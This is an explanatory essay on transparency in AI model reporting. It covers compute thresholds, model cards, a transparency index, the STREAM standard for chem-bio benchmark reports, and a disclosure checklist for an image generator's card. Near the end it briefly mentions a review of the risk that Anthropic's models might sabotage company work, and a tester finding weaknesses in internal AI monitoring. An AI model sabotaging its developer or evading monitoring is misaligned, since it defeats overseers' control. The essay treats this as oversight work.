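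Most stand-alone image generators are too small to qualify in any case. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. By that rule, Qwen-Image 2.1, which has 7 billion parameters, would need about 2.4 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 operations. If each picture counts as 1,000 tokens, that is 2.4 billion pictures, counting repeats. A large company could plausibly train on that many, but not on the 2.4 trillion needed to reach 10^26. Alibaba published the model's weights, so it may also be exempt from some of the EU's documentation duties, depending on the license.

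The calculation is different for an image generator built on a language model, because both state laws count the original training run as well as any later modification. Gemini 3.1 Flash Image is based on Gemini 3 Flash, so if Gemini 3 Flash took more than 10^26 operations, the image version is over the threshold however little training Google added. Google's card for the image model doesn't include a compute figure, so readers can't tell whether it is. OpenAI's image generators are even harder to assess, because the company has declined to specify how Images 2.0 makes its pictures.

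If SB 53 applies, Google's card includes some of the information the law requires. It gives the month of publication, the types of output and the intended uses, and refers readers to other Gemini cards for restrictions on use and tests of severe risk. It doesn't list supported languages or mention outside evaluators, though Google may cover both elsewhere. SB 53 doesn't require the preference ratings in the card.

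### Model cards and the transparency index

Voluntary standards ask for more capability results than the laws do. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed model cards in a 2019 paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card would be a page or two long and cover who made the model, what it is for, how its makers tested it, and on what data. Their main idea was to break the results down by group. For a model that detects smiles in photographs, for example, they reported error rates separately for men and women, and for older and younger people.

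Google's image cards keep much of this outline, including intended uses, limitations and test results, but they break down the results by task rather than by the people pictured. The card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, for example, shows how well the model makes infographics but not whether it draws some groups of people less accurately than others.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies on how much they disclose. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point, on subjects from training data to the effects of a model after release. These are the scores from the December 2025 edition:

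| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| Mistral | 18 |
| Midjourney | 14 |
| xAI | 14 |

The average is 41, or 36 without IBM. The 2024 average was 58, but the researchers have since changed both the indicators and the list of companies, so not all of the drop comes from companies disclosing less.

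Midjourney, the one company on the list known mainly for image generation, tied for last place with xAI, whose best-known product is a chatbot. A single company is weak evidence about image generators in general.

The index measures how much a company discloses, so a high score doesn't mean that any particular number is reliable. It also covers so many subjects that a company could improve its score considerably without adding detail to its benchmark footnotes.

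### STREAM and the comparison of model reports

STREAM, published in August 2025, is a narrower and more technical standard. It lists what a developer should report about benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It doesn't cover red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, or experiments with human participants.

The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and grading, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, the model's results, a human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders, so fewer than 28 usually apply to one test.

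In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and the remaining seven were met by none.

Individual tests met a much smaller share of the criteria than that combined result. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory test and 8 of 22 for a set of long written questions. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19.

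The researchers also worked through cases in which a missing detail changed the meaning of a score:

- OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. It had used a version with one correct choice per question. On the harder version that the test's designers recommend, where a model has to find every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.
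- Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When the researchers added scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. On the virology test, however, the experts had taken the harder version, so that comparison favors the model.
- Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons without giving an example, so readers can't tell whether it tests simple recall or planning. With so few questions, a score of 50% also has a standard error of almost 9 points.

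No report included an example question, full details of how the testers prompted the model, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusion. The last omission is probably the most serious for a reader who wants to check that conclusion.

The researchers who made this comparison also helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could grade some items differently. They did send their assessments to the companies before finalizing them. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the results show what developers did without the standard and aren't evidence that they ignored it.

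### Do hazard reports support their conclusions?

Critics went further in 2025. They argued that the three companies' published results often failed to support the conclusion that the models were safe.

In its report on o3, OpenAI judged that the model was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats but had not reached that point. The model did well on the first of its four biology tests and matched or beat the expert baseline on the others. Those results don't show that the model fell short, and OpenAI didn't explain what other evidence supported its judgment.

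Critics made similar points about the other two companies. Google didn't specify which scores would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many tests, but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests its decision depended on.

They also argued that companies underestimated their models by testing them badly. When Google DeepMind allowed a model several attempts at a set of AI research tasks, its score rose from about 0.15 to 0.72. Outside researchers used better methods to repeat Meta's tests of a model's hacking skills, and the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. The model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests hadn't established that.

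The companies' conclusions are defensible because making a weapon takes materials and practical skill as well as knowledge. A model can therefore beat experts on a written test without being much help to a novice. A low score on an easy test is evidence of safety, though a high score is only weak evidence of danger. But once a model scores high on every test, the company needs other evidence to support a claim that it is safe.

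The researchers who compared the reports with STREAM accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together rather than bind themselves to fixed cutoffs, because the science of these tests is young. They still think a company should state publicly in advance what kind of results would worry it, and should be free to revise that list later. OpenAI acknowledged in the o3 report that its tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do.

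Companies now often apply stricter safeguards without waiting for proof of danger, as OpenAI did in biology for Images 2.5. But the criticism still applies when a company uses an unpublished score to rule out a risk, as OpenAI did in cybersecurity for the same product.

Outsiders also see more of the evidence than they used to. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic gave METR internal documents and answered its questions for a review of the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. Separately, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Unlike a table of scores, a review like this can test a company's reasoning, but readers have to trust the reviewer about anything the company keeps confidential.

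SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments and prohibits them from misleading the public about catastrophic risk. It doesn't require them to explain how their results led to their conclusions.

### A checklist for image generators

STREAM doesn't cover image quality, but a much shorter list in the same spirit would catch most of the gaps in image-generator launches. Here are eight items, filled in for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image card of February 2026:

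| Item | What the card gives | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name, base model, and results with and without thinking and search, but no exact version name for programmers | Partly |
| Prompt set and size | A public set, GenAI-Bench, for two rows and no named set for the other seven, with no sizes | Partly |
| Raters and instructions | People compared pictures side by side, but the card has no number of raters, selection method or instructions | No |
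| Rivals and their settings | Three rivals by name, without their settings | Partly |
| Number of comparisons | Nothing | No |
| Meaning of the error margin | A ± figure for every rating, without a definition | No |
| Failures | Six weaknesses in words, without rates | Partly |
| Outside check | Nothing on picture quality | No |

None of the eight items is complete, although the card is among the more detailed documents any company has published for an image generator.

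The exact version matters because Google says it may update the card as it improves the model. Without version names, a reader comparing two copies of the card couldn't tell whether the model or the test had changed.

Publishing a failure rate would also make the ratings easier to interpret. The card mentions occasional timeouts, and image generators refuse some prompts, but the card doesn't specify how the ratings treated prompts for which a model returned no picture. Suppose one of two equally good models returns no picture for 3% of prompts. The models tie if the tester drops those prompts, but if the tester counts them as losses, the model that failed wins only 48.5% of comparisons and falls about 10 points behind, which is more than the margin on most of Google's ratings.

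The card mentions evaluators from outside the model's development team, but they assessed responsibility and safety. The card also doesn't indicate that they came from outside Google.

### What the missing items would cost

Google could fill most of the gaps with almost no effort. It must already know the model version, the number of prompts and comparisons, the rivals' settings and the formula behind its error margins, because it couldn't have produced the table without them. It could give the number of raters and how it chose them in one more sentence. Competitors might learn a little about what Google values in a picture if it published the instructions to raters, but this seems a minor drawback.

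If Google published its private prompts, however, other developers could train on them. Google would then have to write new ones and could no longer compare new models with old ones on the same test. Some of the prompts are also based on popular uses of earlier models, so publishing them could raise privacy questions if they resemble customers' requests.

Google could reduce these drawbacks by publishing the size and categories of each prompt set, along with an example or two. The STREAM comparison recommends this for private biology tests, because publishing one example carries much less risk of contamination than publishing the whole set. Google could also publish prompts when it retires them.

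Measuring an image generator's failure rate takes little work, but publishing it may hurt the developer commercially. Checking 1,000 pictures at a minute each takes about 17 hours, and would measure a failure rate of 5% with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. A company that reports a 5% failure rate may look worse than a rival that fails 10% of the time and doesn't mention it. No company gains much by publishing first, which is an argument for a shared standard or a legal requirement.

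An outside check is the most burdensome option for the developer, which has to pay for it or find someone who will, give outsiders access before launch, and possibly delay the release. For AI models that companies use internally, Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing high-level summaries and sharing sensitive details with regulators or with trusted outsiders under confidentiality agreements. They concede that a reviewer might still object to what it finds. An image developer could similarly let an evaluator see its private prompts, repeat a few hundred comparisons with the evaluator's own raters, and publish how often those raters agreed with the developer's.
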